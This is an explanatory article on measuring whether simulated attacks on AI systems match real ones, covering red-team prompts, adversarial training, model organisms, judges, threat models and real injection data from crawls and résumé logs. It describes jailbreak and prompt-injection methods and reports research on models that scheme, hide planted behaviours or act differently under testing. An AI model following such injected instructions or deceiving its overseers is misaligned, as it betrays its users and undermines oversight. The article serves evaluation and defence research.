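# How to Check Whether Simulated Attacks on AI Systems Resemble Real Ones

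## Stand-in attacks and why they are used

A stand-in attack, or proxy threat, is an artificial threat that researchers use in place of a real one when they test or train an AI system. These systems are mostly large language models, which are networks that learn from huge quantities of text to continue any text they are given. They now work as chatbots and as agents that browse the web, edit files and send messages for a user. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to stick to the user's task, and other people try to get around that training. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Researchers also worry that, without any outside attacker, a model could come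 out of training with aims its developer did not intend and conceal them.

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how well it will withstand these attacks. For many of the most important threats, nobody has real attacks to test it with.

### Why real attacks run short

Some of the attacks researchers want to study have not happened yet. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence of the failures they feared most, in which a model behaves well while its developer is watching so that it can pursue another goal later. They thought this was partly because such a failure requires several abilities at once, including an understanding of the model's own situation. More recently, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point to early signs that models can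 scheme, or use strategic deception to get round safety tests. They also argue that the field still lacks cases that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and an unlabelled case is little use for checking a method. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for using artificial cases, which is that the truth about naturally arising misbehaviour is often unknown.

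New kinds of model also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured, and paused access to it.

Other attacks have happened, but the records are private. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) were able to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because they work at OpenAI. Even that collection left out enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not agreed to the use of their data. Outsiders can use public collections of chats, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts in the same study.

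Some attacks are also too dangerous to run. A fully real test of whether an agent will leak private data would put real private data at risk. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, therefore have their attacking model go after simulated data. They also say that human testers, prompted models and live use supply so few attacks for training that a model quickly learns those particular patterns and stays open to an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it.

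### Three kinds of stand-in

One kind of stand-in attack is the red-team prompt, an input that a tester writes to provoke unwanted behaviour so that a developer can find and fix it. Language models can write these in bulk. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write half a million questions for a chatbot and another to judge which of the chatbot's replies were offensive. The judging model flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 per cent.

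That last model was the judge. People cannot read half a million replies, so most work of this kind uses an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with grading instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. The 3.7 per cent therefore depends on the questions, the chatbot and the judge.

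A developer who can produce attacks in bulk can also train on them. In adversarial training, the developer searches for attacks that make the current model fail, adjusts the model until it resists them, then searches again against the adjusted model. GPT-Red, a recent and very large example, is a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections by playing it against a population of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defender for resisting while still finishing its task. It then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6.

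A stand-in can also skip the prompt. A network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. A latent-space perturbation changes those numbers directly. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) searched for a change of limited size, in one chosen layer, that made the model perform as badly as possible, and then trained the model to perform well despite it. The researchers hoped that failures that are hard to find by trying inputs might be easier to trigger by changing activations, and that the training would also help with inputs nobody had thought of. They did not expect real attackers to have access to the activations. More recent work applies the method to jailbreaks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and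 colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as simulating jailbreak failures. The researcher changes the activations until the model complies with a harmful request, then trains it to refuse under the same change.

In a model organism, the artificial part is the model itself, which researchers deliberately give a known fault so that they can study the fault or the tools meant to detect it. The name comes from biology. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the laboratory to understand it. Researchers usually plant the fault by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret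 geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it further not to confess when asked. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession, which produced 56 models. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score an investigator's guess as right or wrong, which they could not do with a fault that arose by itself.

Model organisms differ in how directly researchers induced the fault. Hubinger and colleagues describe four degrees of realism. At the lowest, a model misbehaves because someone explicitly trained or told it to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the second, the fault appears in a training set-up chosen to make it likely, and at the third, it appears under ordinary training. At the highest, the fault appears even though the developer designed the training to prevent it, which gives some evidence about how likely it is in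 practice. The AuditBench models are at the lowest degree.

Some stand-in attacks are partly real. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) extracted the tactics that real users had tried in about 17,000 chatbot prompts, then had a language model combine them into new attacks.

### Four uses, four kinds of resemblance

Researchers use stand-ins to find faults, train a defence, test a detector, and estimate how often harm will occur. How realistic a stand-in needs to be depends on its purpose.

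Stand-in attacks need to resemble real ones least when the goal is to find faults. The attack has to be one that a real attacker could carry out, so GPT-Red may alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. It hardly matters how often anyone would think of the attack. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives a factor of 20. A test that finds no failure barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, however many prompts the tester tries.

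A stand-in can look nothing like a real attack and still be useful for training a defence, provided that the model learns something from it that carries over to real attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that many of the internal states they train on could not arise from any real input. Yet in their image-recognition experiment, training on these states protected the model better against 18 unfamiliar types of attack than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training, which used small changes to the pixels, left most versions of the model weaker against the unfamiliar attacks than before. Stand-ins do need to produce a range of harmful replies. Chen and colleagues complain that earlier perturbation methods kept producing much the same one, whereas real jailbreaks draw out role-play, hypothetical scenarios, computer code and replies in other languages, so a model can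 learn to resist one kind of harmful reply and remain vulnerable to the others.

A detector is a tool that looks for signs of misbehaviour, often in the activations, so a stand-in has to match the real thing in whatever the detector reads, not just in outward behaviour. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared organisms with the models they came from and found that fine-tuning had left marks in the activations even on unrelated text. An investigating agent that could see those marks was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. A detector might do well on such organisms by picking up these marks, then miss a fault that left none. Organisms can also make a detector look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your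 model organism*, found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, and that one standard tool for reading activations recovered less of the planted behaviour from the more damaged organisms.

Deception detectors may also be tested on behavior that only resembles strategic deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer any user called Alice incorrectly. The model misleads Alice, but probably as a trained reflex rather than an attempt to change what she believes. Nobody knows whether this reflex and strategic deception have much in common inside the network, so detecting the reflex may be only weak evidence that a detector would catch strategic deception.

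Estimating how often harm will occur is the most demanding use of stand-in attacks, because the test must include the same mixture of inputs as real use, including ordinary ones, in the same proportions. Developers usually choose test prompts that are difficult or likely to cause failures, which Williams and colleagues say gives a distorted slice of what a model receives in use. The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured rate of harm. When Perez and colleagues trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7 per cent to over 40 per cent, with no change to the chatbot. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot would insult its users. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which can make an estimate wrong even when the mixture is right.

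### Fidelity, coverage and two sorts of error

A set of stand-ins can fall short in fidelity, coverage or both. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in matches the real threat in the respects that the conclusion depends on. Coverage is the share of real attacks, present or future, that the stand-ins represent. The model that wrote provocative questions had a coverage problem. A person could have typed any of its questions, and each tested the chatbot fairly, but 78 per cent contained the same word because the model had found one pattern that worked and mostly repeated it.

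Suppose an agent handles a company's mail, and over the coming year 60 per cent of the attacks on it will arrive through linked web pages, 30 per cent through attachments and 10 per cent through calendar invitations. The attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time through web pages, 20 per cent through attachments and 50 per cent through invitations, so the true attack success rate is 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 per cent. If a tester knows only about the web-page attacks and copies them perfectly, fidelity is as high as it can be, but coverage is 60 per cent and the measured success rate will tend to be near 10 per cent.

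With 100 attempts, chance alone could easily put the result anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. This random error shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 attempts, the result will nearly always fall between 9 and 11 per cent. The gap between 10 and 17 per cent is systematic error, and running more web-page attacks will not close it. The larger test is in one way more misleading, because it gives a wrong answer with a narrow margin of error. A second tester might imitate all three routes, but so clumsily that the agent recognises a test and takes unusual care. That test would have complete coverage, but its result would still be wrong because the attacks lacked fidelity.

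Random error can at least be calculated. Kaur calculates that if harm occurs on one prompt in 100, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5 per cent. For harm on one prompt in 100,000, the same calculation gives roughly 300,000 prompts. The prompts must also be approximately independent, which thousands of variations on one idea are not. Real conversations are appealing partly because a uniform sample contains each type of past use in its true proportion. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends largely on sampling enough conversations and using an audit sensitive enough to detect the harm. Such a sample still cannot contain an attack that nobody has tried.

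The judge also introduces systematic error. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with the majority votes of human readers on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97 per cent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was not harmful. One general chat model caught only 6 per cent of the harmful replies. At those error rates, if people would count 40 out of 100 attacks as successful, the classifier would report about 47 successes and the chat model about 3.

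These mistakes may affect some attacks more than others, which matters when comparing a stand-in with the real thing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had already marked as harmful. Other judges' accuracy on replies of this kind often fell close to chance, and it varied with the attack, the model and the subject. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of methods that sample many replies and keep the one most likely to count as harmful. Two sets of attacks can therefore differ in measured success because one is better at fooling the judge.

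## Saying what a stand-in must share with the real attack

The first step, before comparing a stand-in with anything, is to write down a claim that some possible result would contradict. The claim that a model "resists prompt injection" is too vague for this. If someone then produces a successful injection, the tester can reply that it was an unusual one, or that the attacker had more access than the test assumed.

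Researchers working on image classifiers began to insist on threat models after other people quickly broke most of the defences they proposed. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that every defence needs one, because without it either no experiment can refute the defence or almost any experiment can. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a well-specified claim, that the defended classifier is 90 per cent accurate when the attacker has full access to the network and may change each pixel by at most 0.031. Anyone can test that claim by attacking the classifier under the same conditions.

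What it takes to refute a claim also depends on its form. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) separates certified claims from empirical ones. A certified claim is that no permitted change will alter the classifier's answer for a given input, so a single counterexample refutes it. An empirical claim of 90 per cent accuracy allows for failures, so one more failure does not contradict it. Claims about how well language models withstand attack are nearly always empirical claims about rates, so a tester has to specify what the rate measures.

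### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out a framework for this in January 2026, using jailbreaks as their example. Their threat model has three parts. The success criteria define which replies to which requests count as undesirable. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers want met and how often each comes up. The conditions cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as whether they can develop the attack on the target or only on another model.

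Together with a rule for counting repeated attempts, these parts define the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution. Testers don't observe this probability directly. They estimate it with an attack success rate, which they measure using a finite list of requests and one particular judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its own probability. Accurate measurement is not enough if the definition is poor. For example, a researcher could define an undesirable reply as any that contains the word "hibiscus", measure perfectly how often such replies occur, and learn nothing about safety.

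Their example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study that tested jailbreaks on a Llama 2 chat model and reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an established one. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the model's random sampling. They picked the most harmful-looking reply and counted a success if the judge agreed it was harmful. For the established method, they collected one reply to each request. If each reply has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would therefore have a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

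Retrying can account for much of the success that a study credits to a clever attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The figures of 0.89 and 0.31 may both be accurate, but they describe different attackers. The higher figure applies to someone who can ask hundreds of times and recognise a good answer. It would be a poor estimate of success for an attacker who hides one instruction in one email and cannot retry.

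Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that such choices can reverse a ranking. Against one small open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat an attack that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies per request, while the fiction attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

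In the same study, one measure of attack success proved invalid. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0 per cent for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were gave a rate of 2.7 per cent. When the researchers read 50 replies from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

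A judge can mislead even when it is equally accurate on both sides of a comparison. If the true success probability is α, the expected rate is

(share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 0.5 for two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failures, so the expected measured success rate is 0.46. On the second, it correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failures, so the expected measured rate is 0.60. Chouldechova and colleagues use these two rates to show how equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ.

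The list of requests can be invalid too. When ten prompts that an earlier study had filed as forbidden political activity were re-examined, complying with only one was judged to clearly break the developer's policy. Seven were judged borderline and two clearly allowed.

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about comparing systems and attack methods, but comparing a stand-in with a real attack has to meet the same conditions. For the company mail agent described earlier, a tester might write that the attackers are outsiders who can send mail but cannot see the agent's instructions, that they want confidential files, that they get one attempt per message, and that they succeed if a file leaves the company. A stand-in attacker that can read the agent's instructions would not match this description of the real attack, and neither would a test that counts a success whenever the agent mentions a file.

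### Four claims about a stand-in

Which of these differences matter depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A tester may claim that a failure is possible, that the stand-in works by the same mechanism as the real attack, that it is representative of real attacks, or that it is at least as strong as real attacks.

Showing that a failure is possible takes the least evidence. One case is enough if the attack stays within the stated conditions, the reply meets the success criteria and other people can reproduce it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their argument because it produces examples, not measurements. The case must also expose a new weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without doing so.

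A stand-in shares a mechanism with the real attack if both make the model fail for the same reason, so a repair or detector developed on one should work on the other. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of AI systems. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but even there the reviewers could not tell whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or matching a pattern suggested by the artificial prompts. To separate such explanations, a tester needs a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Another approach is to train the model on the stand-in and see whether the protection carries over to the real attack.

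Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tried the second approach on classifiers, with mixed results. One classifier detected traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The unrealistic attack changed its inputs in ways that are impossible for real traffic, but training on it raised accuracy against the realistic attack to 100 per cent on all three datasets, including one where accuracy had been zero. With film reviews, training on misspelled words raised accuracy against an attack that replaces words with synonyms from 12.2 to 19.6 per cent, and training on a different synonym attack raised it to 27.5 per cent. For malware detection, training on the unrealistic attack gave little or no protection.

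To explain the results, the researchers compared how each attack moved an input, measured in the classifier's input features or, for text, in its last layer. In the malware case, the unrealistic attack moved inputs in different directions from the realistic one, and much less far. In the text and botnet cases, the directions nearly matched, with average similarities between 0.88 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because protection was much weaker for text than for botnets even though the directions matched about as closely. The realistic text attack also reached a wider spread of points, and training on four times as many misspelled examples did not make up for that. Similar movement can support a claim about why a stand-in works, but a test on the real attack is stronger evidence.

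A tester who calls stand-ins representative is claiming that their success rate estimates the success rate of real attacks. The stand-ins then have to match the real attacks in every part of the threat model and in the number of attempts. To support the claim, the tester runs a sample of real attacks from a stated population against the same model as the stand-ins, and scores both sets with a judge whose errors on each set have been checked. A gap between the two success rates larger than sampling error would refute the claim.

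Making simulated attacks at least as strong as real ones is a different goal from making them representative, and the two compete for testers' time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares 50 testers who spend an hour each across many kinds of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on one kind. The first plan covers more of what attackers might do, while the second produces stronger attacks.

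### When a stronger stand-in would be enough

The attraction of the "at least as strong" claim is that it seems to make a sample of real attacks unnecessary. Let R be the set of attacks that real attackers could use, and S the set that the tester searches. If S contains all of R, then

worst result over R ≤ worst result over S.

If the tester finds the worst attack in S and the model withstands it, the model will withstand every real attack, including those nobody has tried yet. This kind of search can also find failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

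The argument assumes that S contains R and that the search finds the worst case. The test's design sometimes guarantees the first assumption. An attacker who knows everything about a defence can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a model that is secure against the fully informed attacker is also secure against the less informed one, other things being equal. A tester who gives the stand-in attacker full knowledge therefore doesn't have to guess how much real attackers will find out.

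In other cases the real attacks lie outside the set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade software that recognises copyrighted video. Much of the research on defences at the time allowed an attacker only restricted, often small, changes to an image. The pirates cropped the picture or filmed a television screen, and their viewers did not mind. A detector could withstand every small change and still miss all of these streams. Carlini and colleagues conceded that small-change tests do not match real threats, but defended them by arguing that a model that fails one will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That argument does not show that a model that passes is safe from real attacks. A later section considers whether tests that change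 a model's activations also leave out the real attacks.

With language models, a tester might try to satisfy the first premise by letting S include every possible text. S then covers every prompt an attacker could type, though not an attacker who can retrain the model. But the second premise becomes much harder to satisfy. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is usually intractable even for small changes to images. Rando and colleagues explain that text is harder still, because nobody has a precise formula for harm that a search could maximise, and because text consists of separate symbols, so a search cannot improve an attack by tiny steps as it can with pixels. In early 2025 they judged that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Developers have since trained automated attackers on the scale of GPT-Red, but any search may miss an attack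 stronger than those it finds.

The shortfall can be large even within one type of attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports testing three versions of one jailbreak method on a small open model. The best version succeeded on 69 per cent of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88 per cent. A tester who ran only the best version would have underestimated the success rate of an attacker with all three by 19 percentage points.

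A higher average success rate also doesn't show that a stand-in is stronger in the sense the argument requires. Suppose a stand-in succeeds on 40 goals out of 100 and a real attack succeeds on only 10. Those 10 may all be among the 60 on which the stand-in failed. A developer could then fix everything the stand-in found, and the real attack could still succeed on the same 10 goals.

A tester can at least check the strength of a search by running it on a model known to have the weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. In Kaur's illustration, a complete attack campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, finding nothing reduces those odds by only a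 third. The success rate against unsafe models is 90 per cent in both cases, so that rate alone does not determine how strongly a clean result suggests the model is safe. The hundreds of prompts in a campaign count as one trial, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last. A positive control can expose a weak search, as adaptive attackers have often done after the fact, but it cannot prove that a search has found the worst case.

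### Correcting the mixture

A tester who cannot establish an upper bound has to estimate the success rate, and the mix of attacks then matters as much as the attacks themselves. If a test copies three families of attack perfectly but in the wrong proportions, its estimate can still be wrong.

| Attack family | Success rate | Share of test | Contribution to test result | Share of real attacks | Contribution to real result |
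|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 80% | 1.6 | 30% | 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 30% | 3.0 |
| C | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 40% | 16.0 |
| All | | 100% | 5.1% | 100% | 19.6% |

The test gives an overall success rate of 5.1 per cent, while real attackers succeed 19.6 per cent of the time, even though the test's rate for each family is exactly right. In the framework's terms, the two totals estimate different population quantities.

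The wrong mixture can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. If the three families succeed against a second model 4, 12 and 10 per cent of the time, its test result is 5.5 per cent, slightly worse than the first model's. But attacks in the real mixture succeed against it 8.8 per cent of the time, less than half the first model's rate.

A tester who knows each family's share of real attacks can correct the estimate without running another attack. The tester multiplies each family's measured rate by its real share and adds the results, which gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 19.6 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one from a test that used the real proportions. In a test of 1,000 attacks, only 50 would come from family C, which accounts for most of the corrected estimate, so the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 14 to 25 per cent. If the 1,000 attacks had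 matched the real proportions, the interval would have been about 17 to 22 per cent.

Reweighting also depends on the shares being right. If family C makes up 20 per cent of real attacks and the other two make up 40 per cent each, the estimate falls to 12.8 per cent. Reweighting corrects only the proportions, so if the test's version of family C is a poor imitation that succeeds 15 per cent of the time, giving it more weight will not make up the 25 percentage points by which it falls short of the real attack.

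When a test leaves out a family of attacks, the tester has no measured rate to reweight for that family. A tester who has never heard of family C would give A and B a weight of one half each, because they are equally common among the real attacks the tester knows of, and would report 6 per cent. If the tester knows that 40 per cent of real attacks are of some untested kind, then A and B contribute 3.6 points and the rest contribute between 0 and 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 43.6 per cent.

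Kaur states that harmless replies in a test, however many, place no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless some assumption links the test's inputs to the real ones, because the harmful cases may lie almost entirely among inputs the test rarely includes. One such assumption is a limit on the share of real attacks that the test leaves out. If that share is at most 5 per cent, the untested attacks can add at most five percentage points to the overall rate of harm. To defend such a limit, a tester needs a collection of real attacks gathered without using the test's list of attack families.

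## Gathering real attacks to compare against

A reference set is a collection of real attacks, or of real use, that a tester compares stand-ins against. To build one, testers can search the public web, read the logs of deployed systems, use published collections of chats, hold competitions, pay outsiders to report new attacks, or rely on what developers disclose about misuse. None of these gives a random sample of real attacks. If the stand-ins differ from the reference set, either one may be unrepresentative, so a tester has to know how the real attacks were collected.

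Prompt injection is easier to study in the field than jailbreaking because an attacker has to leave an injection somewhere an AI system will read it, and researchers can often look there too. A jailbreak usually stays in a private conversation.

### What web crawls pick up

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked every match. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The rest were 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, including some found through two services that scan internet-connected machines. In the Common Crawl data alone, about eight addresses in a million contained an injection.

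Few of these were attacks in the ordinary sense. Site operators had placed 78 per cent of them on their own sites. Roughly 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to make bots reveal themselves. The largest group, about 8,900, tried to disrupt the system reading the page, usually by making it produce rubbish. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. (An injection could have more than one purpose.)

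About 95 per cent of the injections were copies of just 54 templates, which makes it hard to say how common each type is. One template appeared 1,463 times but on only two sites, while another appeared 1,023 times across 1,018 sites. The first is more common by number of injections, but the second is about 500 times more common by number of sites. A tester who wants to reweight test results by each type's share of real attacks has to choose whether to count injections or sites.

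The search method also shaped the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but they were bound to find mostly that kind because many of their search phrases were commands to drop earlier instructions. They took the phrases from earlier research and published reports, so this method cannot give a tester attacks collected independently of the usual research categories. They describe their count as a lower bound that may leave out injections that are disguised, in other languages, in images, or shown only to AI agents.

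In a study published in April 2026, Google searched several snapshots of Common Crawl for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious ones were unsophisticated, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where people have seen injections too.

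A crawl can show that someone planted an injection, but not whether any AI system read or followed it. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different ones. The models followed the injections 3.9 per cent of the time when they received the page as plain text, with a rate of 8 per cent for small models. The overall rate was only 0.2 per cent when they received the server's raw response, partly because models sometimes failed to process such long inputs at all.

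Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found quite different web injections in the company's monitoring data. In 14.2 per cent of cases, the attacker aimed to destroy data, whereas only about 1 per cent of injections in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues tried to make the system run harmful commands of any kind. Unit 42 also classed 37.8 per cent of delivery methods as plainly visible text, but the crawl researchers judged 87 per cent of their injections invisible to a human visitor. This difference in visibility is partly because more than half of the crawl's injections were in technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. A security company's monitoring probably also leans towards malicious sites. Simulated attacks that matched one collection would therefore not match the other.

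### Logs of systems in use

Logs come closer to the attacks a working system receives. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 job applicants' résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company. They used fixed rules to find text that software would extract from the file but a person would not see on the page, then used a language model to assess whether the applicant had meant to manipulate the screening.

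The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent. After checking by hand, the researchers estimated that 14 per cent of these were false alarms. To look for missed cases, they read 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged, and found no hidden injections. This check cannot rule out a substantial number of misses. If 3 per cent of such résumés contained injections, three times the rate the detector found, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20.

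In over 90 per cent of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden lists of skills, qualifications or phrases from the job advertisement rather than instructions. The researchers call this prompt injection too, but some of it dates from 2019, before screening with language models was common, and was presumably aimed at keyword-matching software.

Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in one dataset and 4.3 per cent in the other, or roughly 140 résumés. About 60 per cent of these combined several techniques, for example by telling the model to drop its task and supplying a favourable verdict. About 28 per cent were naive, meaning they only told the model what to do. None appeared to come from automated optimisation, in which a program searches for text that makes a particular model comply and often ends up with a meaningless string. With only 140 cases, the true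 share of optimised attacks could still be about 2 per cent. The detector's second stage also had to separate deliberate manipulation from file-conversion errors, so it might have dismissed a hidden meaningless string as an error.

Zhang and colleagues had no record of hiring decisions and did not test the injections, so nobody knows whether they helped the applicants.

The choice of detector can determine which attacks a tester finds in a log. When the researchers tried three general-purpose detectors on a sample that included 100 known injections, one caught seven and another caught five. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly every innocent résumé. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks hide keywords and the other 100 give instructions. A detector that catches 2 per cent of the first kind and half of the second will catch 18 keyword attacks and 50 instruction attacks. A tester who built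 a reference set from its alarms would conclude that about three-quarters of attackers give instructions, when only a tenth do. A set built this way also omits attacks that succeed without anyone noticing.

Logs of chat services could supply real jailbreaks, but companies rarely release them. Lakera, a security company, holds more than 40 million submissions to Gandalf, its game in which players try to talk a chatbot into giving up a password, and keeps the raw logs private. Public chat collections, such as WildChat, record whole conversations and include ordinary use. Their contributors usually know that others may read what they write, so anyone planning a serious crime has a reason to go elsewhere. These collections also contain few injections like those that reach an agent through a web page or an email.

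### Competitions, bounties and disclosures

Competition organisers know that every entry is an attack, and they can record which ones work. LLMail-Inject, for example, invited people to write emails that would divert a simulated assistant protected by several defences. Entrants could see the results of their attempts and try again. Across this and one other competition, only about 2 per cent of distinct submissions achieved their goal, so a description of all the entries mostly describes failed attacks.

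Competitors also work under different conditions from criminals. The organisers choose the goal, a failed attempt matters little, and nobody needs to make money from the attack. Recruited testers can differ from criminals even more. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 adversarial conversations from 48 master's students, who each had two hours to pursue assigned tasks against one small model. What the students tried may be quite unlike what a fraudster would try over a month.

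Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, attract more skilled attackers but favour new kinds of attack. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google combines bounty reports with public disclosures and attacks from its own human and automated testers. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and add it to a catalogue. The catalogue is useful for finding faults, but without duplicates it can't show how often each attack occurs.

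Google then generates synthetic variants of the catalogued attacks. It uses some to train its defences and others to measure how well the defences work. The measurement therefore relies on synthetic attacks, even though the originals may be real. If variants of one original end up in both groups, a defence could also score well because the test attacks resemble those it was trained on.

Developers' misuse reports describe people who were trying to do harm, unlike most competition entries. But they cover only the cases that a developer detected, investigated and chose to publish. They generally leave out the total number of attempts, so a tester cannot use them to calculate an attack success rate.

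The wording of an attack is often not enough to identify or replay it, whatever the source. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that tells its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked it to summarise the document, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A crawl preserves the document but not the user's request, so a tester who replays the attack has to invent the request.

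### Benchmark attacks and attacks on a live defence

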